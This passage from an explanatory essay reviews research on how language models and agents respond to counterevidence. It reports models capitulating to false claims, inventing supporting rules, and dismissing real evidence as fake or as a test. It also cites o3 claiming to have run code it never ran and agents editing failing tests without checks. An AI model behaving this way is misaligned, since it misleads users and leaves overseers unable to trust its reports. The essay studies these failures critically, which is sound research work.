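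The older models usually did so within three to eight turns. Some agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user persuaded them that friends should trust each other. Several newer models rejected such appeals but gave in to general scepticism. They typically conceded that their confidence only reflects patterns in their training data, and then that this applies to the fact in question, before giving up the fact.

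No model kept the fact while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, though this would have been an obvious and reasonable response. The argument that a model can't verify anything for itself applies equally to the claim that the earth is round and the claim that it is flat, so it gives no reason to switch. Lakatos's advice to protect a hard core of claims is very well suited to "two plus two is four", though poorly suited to an invoice total.

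After GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed that the earth is flat, it added that the sun moves above us "like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room", and that ships fade into the distance instead of sinking below the horizon. A model can therefore make both errors in one conversation, first capitulating and then making up assumptions to support its new, false answer. GPT-4o may only have been playing along, though Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that a model openly presented as hypothetical.

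The finding that every model gave way is also weaker than it sounds. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it suspended judgement, even if it never endorsed the falsehood. They ran each conversation five times and recorded a capitulation if it happened in any run. With 20 turns per conversation, a model had 100 opportunities to fail on each fact. If it had an independent 1 percent chance of failing at each one, it would have a 63 percent chance of failing at least once. Turns in a conversation are not independent, so the real figure would differ. The study shows that each model can give way, but not how often it does. Nobody tested people on the same 20 turns for comparison.

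### The climate report

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report that measures how often models back down when challenged. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged climate answers that 15 models had got right, first with simple disagreement, then with a claim of expertise, and finally with made-up evidence. All 15 models gave up some right answers. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

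A model without a search tool can't check whether a study exists, so changing an answer because of made-up evidence is sometimes reasonable. But about eight in ten of the changes came when the user first disagreed, before citing anything. This suggests that disagreement alone accounts for roughly 25 to 28 points of the fall.

Accounts of the report differ on how many models confirmed false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model eventually did, while Global Issues reports this of only some.

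Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report gives no results for individual models in this test. He tried the same three kinds of pressure in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. Claude and Gemini called the claims false in every reply. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling them false in five of its nine conversations, though never at the first objection. His sample is tiny, but it suggests that the report's averages may hide large differences between models.

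In the same report, when researchers asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, even the strongest models were right only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A model that misreads evidence could drop a right answer because of a finding that actually supports it, or keep a wrong answer because it doesn't recognize the counterevidence.

### What kind of challenge works

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared several kinds of pressure on five models that work with both images and text. After a single message, a plain statement of a wrong answer produced an average capitulation rate of 58 percent, compared with 45 percent for an appeal to authority and 40 percent for social pressure. This suggests that an expert's word often doesn't move models more than a stranger's, as it should if they weighed a challenge as evidence. Illingworth saw the opposite with ChatGPT, since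 four of its five lapses came after he said he was a climate scientist. The exact wording of each challenge probably matters a good deal.

Models can also be both too reluctant to change an answer and too easily swayed by criticism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They could measure a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first judgement, which is impossible with people. Having chosen an answer made the models more confident in it and less willing to change it. But the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it.

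Bayes's theorem shows why this second bias is a mistake. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an adviser picks the right one 70 percent of the time, whichever it is. The model should multiply the odds on its answer by 7/3 if the adviser agrees and divide them by 7/3 if the adviser disagrees. A model that starts 60 percent confident should therefore move to 78 percent after agreement and to 39 percent after disagreement. If it moves to 78 percent after agreement but to 20 percent after disagreement, it is treating the same adviser as more reliable when the adviser disagrees.

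The two biases have opposite effects, so they can partly cancel out. A model might change its answer about as often as it should, but in the wrong cases.

### When the challenge comes from a tool

Xu and colleagues' models often overrode a correct result from a tool. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, found the reverse in Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that answers questions about images. They showed it pictures containing a particular object, along with a line of text standing in for an object detector's report. When the text correctly reported that the detector had found the object, the model gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the text falsely reported that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 0.142.

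Telling the model to distrust tool reports that contradicted what it could see raised the figure to 0.461, which reversed less than half of the drop caused by false reports. The instruction did almost no harm when the report was true, as the figure was still 0.991.

The drop would make sense if the model had good reason to think the detector was very accurate. If we treat the two averages as a single case, they fit Bayes's theorem for a model that assigned an 83 percent probability to its own visual judgment being right and assumed the detector was right 97 percent of the time.

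But the tools that this model normally used were much less reliable. Liu and colleagues had another model check 802 tool results against the images. In 309 cases, the tool was wrong and the model's earlier answer was right, so the tools were wrong at least 39 percent of the time. This figure is rough, because two runs of the check disagreed on 35 percent of the results. The model gave up its right answer in 43 of the 309 cases, or 14 percent. It may have kept its right answer more often here because a faulty result does not always contradict the answer as directly as "no object detected" does.

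Liu and colleagues also found that, over almost 16,000 tool calls, the result turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8 percent of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9 percent of the time. Counting only the corrections would make the tools seem far more useful than they were.

### Why a resistance rate needs a capitulation rate

The resistance rate is the share of wrong answers that a model keeps after seeing good evidence against them. The capitulation rate is the share of right answers that it gives up because of pressure or bad evidence. Jiang and colleagues measured only something close to the resistance rate, because they stopped as soon as the solver was right. Their test would not have penalized a solver that abandoned every answer at the first objection. The climate researchers challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect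 score.

Suppose two assistants have the same resistance rate because each keeps half of its wrong answers when shown good evidence. One also gives up half of its right answers when shown bad evidence, so it is equally likely to change its answer whether the evidence is good or bad. The other gives up only 5 percent of its right answers when shown bad evidence, so it can tell good evidence from bad, although it is too cautious.

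University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) describes a study of seven older models, which showed a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 was one of four models that corrected every error when given a second chance, but it was also the easiest of the seven to persuade with increasingly argumentative prompts. This was mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably.

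How much each error matters depends on how often the model is right at first. Suppose a user objects to all 100 of an assistant's answers, and the assistant corrects every wrong answer but gives up a fifth of its right ones. If it started with 50 right answers, it gains 50, loses 10, and ends with 90. If it started with 90, it gains 10, loses 18, and ends with 82. As models become more accurate, capitulation therefore becomes the more harmful error, at least for users who object to everything.

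The rate at which a model keeps wrong answers and the rate at which it drops right ones are comparable only if the challenges are similar. Jiang and colleagues gave detailed, true feedback, while in the climate experiment bare disagreement was mostly enough to change an answer. A model that kept wrong answers in the first experiment and dropped right ones in the second might resist detailed feedback but change its answers under bare disagreement, or it might be worse at competition mathematics than at climate science. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to challenge the same model's right and wrong answers on the same subject and in the same style before combining the rates into a score.

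It also matters which right answers a study counts. If a model guessed correctly, it may be reasonable for it to change its answer when a user objects. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly and still gets right when the options swap places, which removes many lucky guesses. The resulting rate measures how often a model gives up an answer it appears to know, which is closer to what worries people about capitulation. This rate will usually differ from one that covers every right answer, so two studies can report very different figures for the same model without either being wrong.

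## Models that gather and interpret their own evidence

In most of the experiments so far, someone else chose the counterevidence and showed it to the model. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, has to find much of its evidence itself. It can keep a wrong answer without making any excuse if it never runs the check that would contradict it. Suppose the office assistant copied one amount wrongly from the invoice. If it adds up its own list again, it will get 4,318 again, so it would have to go back to the invoice to find the mistake.

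### Tests that can't fail

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and an experimenter told them whether each set followed the rule. The rule was that the numbers increase.

Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" might try 8, 10, 12. The experimenter says yes, but would have said yes under either rule, so the answer shouldn't change anyone's mind. Trying 1, 2, 3 is more useful. That set doesn't fit the guess, so if it follows the hidden rule, the guess must be wrong.

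*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had tried an average of 1.79 sets that did not fit their guess for every set that did, compared with 0.24 for participants whose first announcement was wrong. This preference for evidence that supports what one already thinks is usually called confirmation bias.

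Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that trying sets that fit the guess isn't always a mistake. In Wason's task, such sets can't refute the guess "the numbers go up by two", because any numbers that go up by two also increase. But suppose the guess were "the numbers increase" and the real rule were "each number is two more than the last". Then the experimenter would say no to 1, 2, 3, which fits the guess, and that answer would refute it. People don't know beforehand which situation they are in, so they should try both sets that fit the guess and sets that don't.

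Jhaveri and colleagues gave a similar task to eight models. They ran three of these both with and without a long reasoning trace, which made eleven setups. Each game began with a set of three numbers that followed a hidden rule, such as 79, 43, 31 for the rule "contains a prime". In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed a set and learned whether that set followed the rule. Each setup played 80 games.

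Across the setups, 58 to 88 percent of the sets the model proposed fitted its own guess, and the model found the rule in 6 to 73 percent of games. The researchers then tried two instructions psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the model picks a property of its last set and proposes a set with the opposite property. Under the second, it looks for two rules, one for sets that belong and one for sets that don't, and the neutral labels DAX and MED replace "yes" and "no". The table shows the six setups with long reasoning traces.

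| Model | Tests that fitted the guess | Rules found | With "opposites" | With two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84% | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 76% | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 74% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Together, the two instructions raised the average for these setups from 42 to 56 percent. Without long reasoning, the "opposites" instruction raised the average only from 19 to 25 percent, and asking for two rules lowered it to 13 percent.

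Models tended to find more rules in setups where they more often tried to disprove their guesses, but this can't be the whole explanation. With long reasoning, the share of rules Qwen3-32B found rose from 33 to 41 percent, even though the share of its tests that fitted its guess also rose, from 67 to 88 percent. The "opposites" instruction helped QwQ-32B find more rules but hardly changed the kind of tests it proposed. The hidden rules also varied in how broad they were, and a test that fits the guess can expose a mistake when the rule is narrower than the guess. For example, if the rule is "all three are prime" and the model guesses "all three are odd", it can find its mistake by trying 9, 15, 21.

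The scoring also can't detect when a model finds the rule and then drops it, because a game counted as a success if any of the model's guesses was right. This error resembles capitulation, except that nobody is pressuring the model.

Some evidence suggests that better testing habits carry over to correcting mistakes. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the "opposites" instruction, then gave it competition mathematics problems. Whenever its answer was wrong, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained version solved 60 percent of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 33 percent for the original. Those scores include problems solved at the first attempt, so part of the gain may not come from correction. The gain for the larger Qwen3-32B was small enough to be due to chance.

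### Looking again at the same screen

An agent that runs a useful test still has to read the result correctly. Ding and colleagues tested this with 125 visual puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. The agent looks at a screenshot, clicks or drags something, and gets a new screenshot. People solved 94.1 percent of the puzzles, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1 percent.

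The researchers examined all 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, in one round of the puzzles. These models' full reasoning can be inspected. For each failure, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the "decisive wrong belief", the misreading or false assumption that determined the failure, and recorded how far the agent got in correcting it.

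| How far the agent got | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held a decisive wrong belief | 293 | 100% |
| Questioned it at least once, or mentioned the right alternative | 262 | 89.4% |
| Worked out all or most of the correct solution, with support | 58 | 19.8% |
| Gave up the wrong belief | 22 | 7.5% |
| Ended with the correct view | 19 | 6.5% |

In 68 percent of attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. By then, the typical attempt was only 18 percent of the way through its reasoning. Nearly all of the 19 attempts that ended with the correct view reached it only after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

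In 36 of the 58 attempts that worked out the solution, the agent went back to its first belief. One puzzle asked where a crate would land after four moves across some stacked blocks. Kimi K3 first chose a teal block, but later calculated that the crate would land on a blue one and wrote "CONCLUSION FLIPS". It had also misjudged the height of the blue block, and at that height the crate could not have landed there. This conflict was a small instance of the Duhem-Quine problem, and Kimi K3 resolved it by keeping the mistaken height, rejecting the correct calculation, and returning to teal.

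The agents also produced support for their wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for three kinds of behaviour and marked each as present if it occurred at least once.

| Behaviour | All 293 failures | The 36 that returned to the first belief | The 31 that never questioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported seeing something that was not on the screen | 74% | 86% | 55% |
| Relied on an invented rule about how such puzzles work | 66% | 89% | 16% |
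| Submitted an answer while unsure, to see what would happen | 55% | 81% | 32% |

Qwen3.8-Max invented a rule while solving a puzzle that asked for the three toys behind a red cylinder. The model counted four, including a purple ball. Its reasoning included the possibility that the ball was resting on top of the cylinder, which would explain the extra toy. It then concluded that the ball had to be on the floor, citing a supposed memory that "in these toy CAPTCHAS, stacking doesn't happen". Nothing on the screen supported this rule. This ad hoc rescue didn't explain the extra toy, because with the ball on the floor there are still four. It also fails Schindler's requirement that a supporting theory have its own evidence.

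An agent can also abandon a right answer because it misinterprets evidence. In another puzzle, the task was to find two objects in a room that faced the same way, and Qwen3.8-Max correctly picked a chair and a dog. It then inferred that the chair was turned at an angle because its backrest looked narrower than another chair's, and switched to a wrong pair. The backrest looked narrower only because the chair was farther away.

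Ding and colleagues conclude that models use long reasoning to defend a wrong belief instead of checking it. Their cases show that this happens, but their percentages are weaker evidence than they look.

The main problem with the 7.5 percent figure is that it covers only failed attempts. It leaves out agents that started with a wrong belief, corrected it and solved the puzzle, so it may understate how often these models give up wrong beliefs. Three models playing 125 puzzles each made 375 attempts, 82 of them successful. If every successful agent had started with a wrong belief and given it up, the rate would be 104 out of 375, or about 28 percent. The true rate for these puzzles is therefore still low, somewhere between 7.5 and 28 percent, assuming the labels are right.

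One of the researchers checked the labels for 50 attempts and agreed with 92 percent of them. That is reassuring, but the judge had the correct solution, which may have made wrong beliefs look more obvious than they were. The paper also doesn't list the screenshots among the judge's inputs, so the judge apparently had to rely on descriptions to decide whether an agent had reported something that wasn't there.

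When an agent's evidence is labeled "fabricated", the agent has most often looked again and repeated its first misreading, so the label doesn't have to mean that it made something up to protect its answer. In one maze, Qwen3.8-Max twice reported an open path where there was an unbroken wall. If it saw a path the first time, it may well have seen one the second time. A second look is a poor independent test because it depends on the same faulty perception. Even for the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, misreading the screen caused 57 percent of failures. In one case, a model straightened a crooked photo, checked it, judged it level and submitted it three degrees off.

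The three behaviours were more common in longer reasoning. In the shortest quarter of each model's attempts, 58 percent contained a report of something not on the screen, compared with 85 percent in the longest quarter. But harder puzzles probably lead to longer reasoning, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If an attempt of a certain length has a 58 percent chance of containing such a report, an attempt twice as long has a chance of 1 − 0.42², or 82 percent, even if the model makes such reports at the same rate.

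A better test is to make the same model reason for longer on the same puzzles. When Ding and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting, its success rate rose from 30 to 74 percent. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 67 to 83 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's hardly changed. So longer reasoning can help some models a good deal, and the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read may not be typical.

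### Results that agents collect and don't use

An agent doing scientific work has more freedom, because it decides which experiments to run as well as what the results mean. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a melting crystal. Others required the agent to infer something unknown, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a solution or working out a hidden electrical circuit from measurements. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current models.

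The researchers then studied how the agents had reasoned in a sample of about 620 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements in each trace, and drew links between them. For example, a link might show that a piece of evidence informed a judgement. A program then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns:

- In 68 percent of traces, the agent collected evidence and did not use it.
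- In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested.
- In 71 percent, it never revised a hypothesis.
- In 26 percent, it revised a hypothesis after evidence went against it.
- In 7 percent, it tested one hypothesis in several independent ways.

The first figure seems to reflect a widespread failure to use evidence. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the right one. It then guessed structures one by one without going back to the list.

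An agent can reasonably move on from a result that doesn't favour any of its remaining hypotheses, so unused evidence isn't always a fault. The labelling rules counted every tool result as evidence, including routine ones. This may be why evidence went unused most often in the tasks with a known procedure, in 82 percent of traces, compared with 60 percent in the detective work.

The measure also penalizes thoroughness, because it counts a trace if even one result went unused (Science News, *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and ran the most tools, yet it left at least one result unused in 81 percent of its traces, compared with 35 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

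The labelling model was also told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and each missing link can make evidence look unused. Experts agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels in 25 traces, but they seem to have reviewed only the links the model drew, so the figure is a poor measure of how many it missed.

The 26 percent figure is a share of all traces, and in many of them the agent may never have met contradictory evidence. Science News presents it as how often the agents used such evidence to change their output, which makes it easy to misread. The results for individual models give a better idea of how often agents changed their output when they did meet a contradiction.

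| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Kept the hypothesis and adjusted the tests | 13% | 17% | 4% |

At most 64 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces show either of the first two patterns, since some may show both. The model therefore revised a hypothesis in at least 41 of every 64 such traces, or about two thirds. The same calculation gives at least 47 percent for GPT-4o and 62 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures are rough and leave out contradictions that the agent or the labelling model missed. The paper's appendix also gives two different figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5's revisions, 41 percent in a table and 4 percent in the text. Still, the data don't support the claim that these agents rarely revise a hypothesis when they notice a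 contradiction.

The last row of the table is the closest the study comes to counting rescues. Ríos-García and colleagues call this pattern an ad hoc rescue in one place and list it among the productive habits in another. Both descriptions can be right, because changing a test is good science when it repairs a bad design, but not when the agent keeps changing the test until it gets the result it wants. These cases can look the same in a diagram of links, which doesn't show whether anything was wrong with the test.

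### Blaming the simulation

A single trace can show more about a rescue than the counts do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms in different positions produce different signals. It proposed a molecule with an isopropyl group, which contains two identical clusters of three hydrogens, and simulated that molecule's spectrum to check. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogens, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from only three.

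The agent drew the right conclusion from this evidence, writing "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, arguing that "simulations are approximations and can have errors".

That excuse is partly true, but it doesn't explain this result. Simulations often put a signal in slightly the wrong place, and this one put it at 1.46 ppm when the measured value was 1.43. An error of that kind can't turn three hydrogens into six, because the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure the agent had proposed.

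Agents doing such work can struggle to recover from early mistakes. In a separate experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier failed attempt, on tasks that the agents otherwise solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. When the agents started with all but the last step or two of the failed attempt, they correctly identified molecules or dissolved metals at most 12 percent of the time. On a machine-learning task with a known procedure, they still succeeded at least 40 percent of the time.

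This is stronger evidence than the trace counts, because the researchers decided where each agent started. But inherited beliefs may not be the only cause. The experiment replayed the earlier tool calls, and in the dissolved-metals task each test uses up some of a limited sample. An agent that started late may have had too little sample left to find the right answer.

Agents that diagnose faults in computer systems face the same choice between doubting their hypothesis and doubting their instruments. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, ranging from 3 to 104 billion parameters, alerts from a failing cloud service and three guesses at which component had caused the failure. The best model named the right component and type of fault in only 36 percent of cases on the easier of two systems and 9 percent on the harder one.

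GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the reasoning traces for 16 kinds of mistake. The most common group of mistakes included citing alerts that did not exist. Two mistakes in handling counterevidence were among the best predictors of a wrong diagnosis: settling on a hypothesis too early and keeping a claim after later evidence contradicted it. When either was present, a correct diagnosis was at least 45 percent less likely. The mistakes may not have caused the wrong diagnoses, since a failure that is hard to diagnose could easily produce both.

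None of the study's 16 categories covers an agent that wrongly dismisses an alert as faulty, so it can't show how common that is. The agents' diagnoses generally improved when the researchers withheld the records of calls between services. The records were numerous and noisy, and drew attention away from more useful alerts.

A programming agent whose code fails a test may claim that the test is broken or that the environment has the wrong software version. Such claims are sometimes true, and the agent can usually check them, for example by running the same test on an older version of the program that is supposed to pass. A failure there supports the excuse, and a pass counts against it. An agent that edits or deletes the test without such a check removes the counterevidence without giving any reason to believe its code is correct.

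### Making the agent keep a record

Some researchers have tried to address this by making agents record their hypotheses and what happens to them. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a system called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a prediction and a starting probability. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence and a reason. It may mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. If it can't test a hypothesis any further, it can shelve it with an explanation. Nobody can overwrite earlier entries.

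They tried this with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a particular simulation program favours, and why. Among other hypotheses, the agent proposed that a mechanism involving the electrons of certain metals explained the pattern. It gave this hypothesis a probability of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 in light of the evidence. The agent then proposed a modified version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Readers of the register can see that the second hypothesis replaced a failed first one. Lakatos wanted theories to be judged by exactly this kind of history, which is hard to recover from ordinary logs.

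The protocol changed how the agent worked. A comparison agent that used the same model but only planned its steps spent 83 percent of them on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. Part of this difference was built into the comparison, because only the agent following the protocol had a tool for updating beliefs. Each agent had only three runs, and Takahara and Mizoguchi did not test whether the protocol led to more accurate answers.

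This approach may not do much to stop an agent that is determined to explain away evidence against its answer. A computational result changes the probability only if the agent certifies the result as trustworthy, which it does after seeing the result. In the invoice example, the assistant could record the tool's 4,381, declare it unreliable, and leave the probability of 4,318 unchanged. A reader could find the excuse in the register, but nothing would have stopped the assistant from making it. One remedy would be to make the agent state how reliable a tool is before running it. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest automatic checks or an independent agent to review the evidence.

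Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported, which gives some reason for concern. The researchers accept that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good ideas, or may not have tested these hypotheses hard enough. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, above the threshold for support. If a merged hypothesis includes everything in the hypotheses it came from, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them, and the register could check this automatically.

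How well the protocol works also depends on the model. GPT-5.4-mini left 36 percent of its hypotheses unresolved. In one run, GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses in the register, ran calculations and never attached the results to any of them. This is another failure of uptake, but the register makes it easy to spot.

Another weakness is that an agent allowed unlimited tests will eventually get a favourable result by luck. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that prevents this by making unsuccessful tests count against the hypothesis.

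One agent designs a test and another carries it out, producing a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. POPPER converts each p-value into a score:

*e* = *κp*^(*κ* − 1), where *κ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1

If *κ* is ½, this becomes 1 ÷ (2√*p*). A p-value of 1 gives a score of 0.5, and a p-value of 0.0001 gives a score of 50. POPPER multiplies the scores together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable chance of a false positive. If *α* is 5 percent, the product has to reach 20.

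This works because, if there is no real effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average score is 1. The product is then like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Someone who starts with 1 euro and makes only fair bets has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 euros, however long they play.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein.

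| Test | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Is the gene more active in tissues where the pathway is more active? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do inherited differences in the gene's activity affect the pathway? | No result | |
| Do rare mutations in the gene go with differences in immune function? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

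The formula gives a final product of about 61, so POPPER apparently treated the test with no result as a failure and halved the total.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER in six subjects, including biology and economics, and found that it kept false positives under control and detected more real effects than existing methods. It also judged biological hypotheses about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, in about a tenth of the time.

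The guarantee depends on the auxiliary assumption that each test should find nothing if the main hypothesis is false. The second test in the table may violate this assumption. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active mainly in T cells, a type of white blood cell, so tissues with more T cells would show more of both even if ZAP70 did not regulate interleukin-2. POPPER uses a language model to check whether each test is relevant, but that model can make the same mistake as the one that designed the test.

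POPPER also follows Karl Popper's ideas less closely than its name suggests. It tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, so a successful refutation supports the agent's hypothesis. If the tests keep failing, POPPER reports only that it has not validated the hypothesis, never that the hypothesis is false, and an agent that started with the hypothesis could keep it. Neither protocol has been shown to make an agent more likely to give up a wrong answer or less likely to give up a right one.

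## Cases from public chatbots

Users have recorded many conversations in which a chatbot defends a wrong answer, and some have become famous. Unlike the percentages from experiments, the transcripts preserve the excuses word for word, so readers can sort each excuse into one of the eleven types of response and ask what the chatbot could have checked before making it.

### Disputes about the date

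In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing Chat where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had been released in December 2022, but screenshots of the conversation show Bing Chat replying that it was not out yet. Bing Chat gave the correct date, February 12, 2023, but treated the December release as still to come. When the user objected, it said the year was 2022. The user said their phone showed 2023, and Bing Chat suggested the phone had a virus or the wrong settings. Microsoft confirmed a month later that Bing Chat was running an early version of GPT-4.

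Bing Chat's answer that the film was not out depended on an auxiliary assumption about the current year. To keep the answer, it replaced the correct year with a wrong one, then claimed that the user's phone, which showed the correct year, was faulty. Phones do occasionally show the wrong date, but a faulty phone can't explain why Bing Chat itself had given the year as 2023. It could also have searched the web and confirmed the year on any news site.

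A newer and much stronger model made a similar mistake in November 2025. According to the news site BusinessGhana, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it kept answering that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025, it wrote that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes, and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways" in the images.

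Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 looked up the headlines he had shown it, found that they were real, and apologized for "gaslighting" him.

The model had some basis for treating the articles as fake. People show models invented documents, and by 2025 anyone could generate a convincing image. Without search, the model could not look up the articles. Karpathy also thought he might have been using an earlier version with outdated developer instructions. If those instructions gave an old date, they gave some support to the model's answer.

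But the model could have questioned its own answer without any tool. Developers stop collecting training data before they finish a model, and people then use the model for months or years. A model whose data end in 2024 should therefore expect that it is 2025 or later, even if nobody has told it the date. Karpathy's articles supported something that was already likely, so the model had little reason to assume they were forged. Because the articles were genuine, the model either misread the images or made up the giveaways it described.

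Web search worked as an independent test because the user doesn't normally write the results. But Gemini 3 did not always accept them. One user reported that it doubted the date in a large share of their coding sessions and sometimes doubted web searches too.

In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair (2025) asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The model's standing instructions gave the correct date, November 18, 2025. A summary of its reasoning shows that it thought this date was in the future, doubted that GPT-5 existed, and decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It returned its edits without mentioning any of this. The decision could easily have affected the edits, because an editor who thinks a news report is fiction will check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true.

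In February 2026, another user found the same pattern in Gemini 3 Pro, this time with search on. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had called the search results "alternate reality or satire". For a question about the vice president hosting a podcast, it reasoned that the results were simulated and that someone was testing it. It treated the date in its instructions, February 12, 2026, as further evidence, then planned to answer as if the results were real. The user found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

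These replies are hard to classify because the reasoning fits one type and the answer fits another. The model claims in its reasoning that it is being tested or that the scenario is fictional, but its answer uses the evidence correctly. An observer who saw only the answers would find nothing wrong, even though the model kept its belief about the year and set it aside only to be helpful.

The most worrying step is treating a correct date as a sign of a test, because a model that does this can turn any evidence about the date into support for its mistake. More documents won't help much, as the calculation for "everything is staged" showed. But the model may have had some reason to expect tests. Blair found that it could reproduce a string of characters that researchers put in test materials so that developers can exclude those materials from training data, and she inferred that Google had probably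 trained it on many such tests. During a casual coding task, it gave her probabilities between 10 and 65 percent that it was being evaluated. However, the news a model sees during an evaluation can still be true.

Google DeepMind has since studied which part of training produces this disbelief. A commenter on that study ran a quick comparison and found that two of Google's smaller Gemma models doubted dates only slightly more than Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. So the problem may not be specific to Google's models.

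The same commenter quoted a "manifesto" by an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was working in AI Village, a public project in which several models use computers to pursue open-ended goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have "irrefutable proof of a hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system" and described the adversary's methods as ranging from "reality fabrication to psychological warfare".

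People attack AI agents, so an agent on the open internet shouldn't rule out an adversary. But websites also break and agents misclick, and an adversary who can fabricate reality would explain any of these failures equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have tested a narrower claim by asking another agent to repeat the failed step on that agent's computer. If the step worked there, the problem was probably Gemini's own computer or clicks. If it failed there too, a bug in the website would still be far more likely than an adversary.

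### Claims about work the model never did

A chatbot can also accept that its answer is wrong and make up a story about how it produced it. In April 2025, the AI research lab Transluce reported on more than 1,000 conversations that human testers and AI agents held with a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code, but in 71 of the conversations it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

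In one conversation, a tester asked for a random prime number. The model gave a number and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the tester objected that the number was not prime, the model said it had miscopied the number into the chat.

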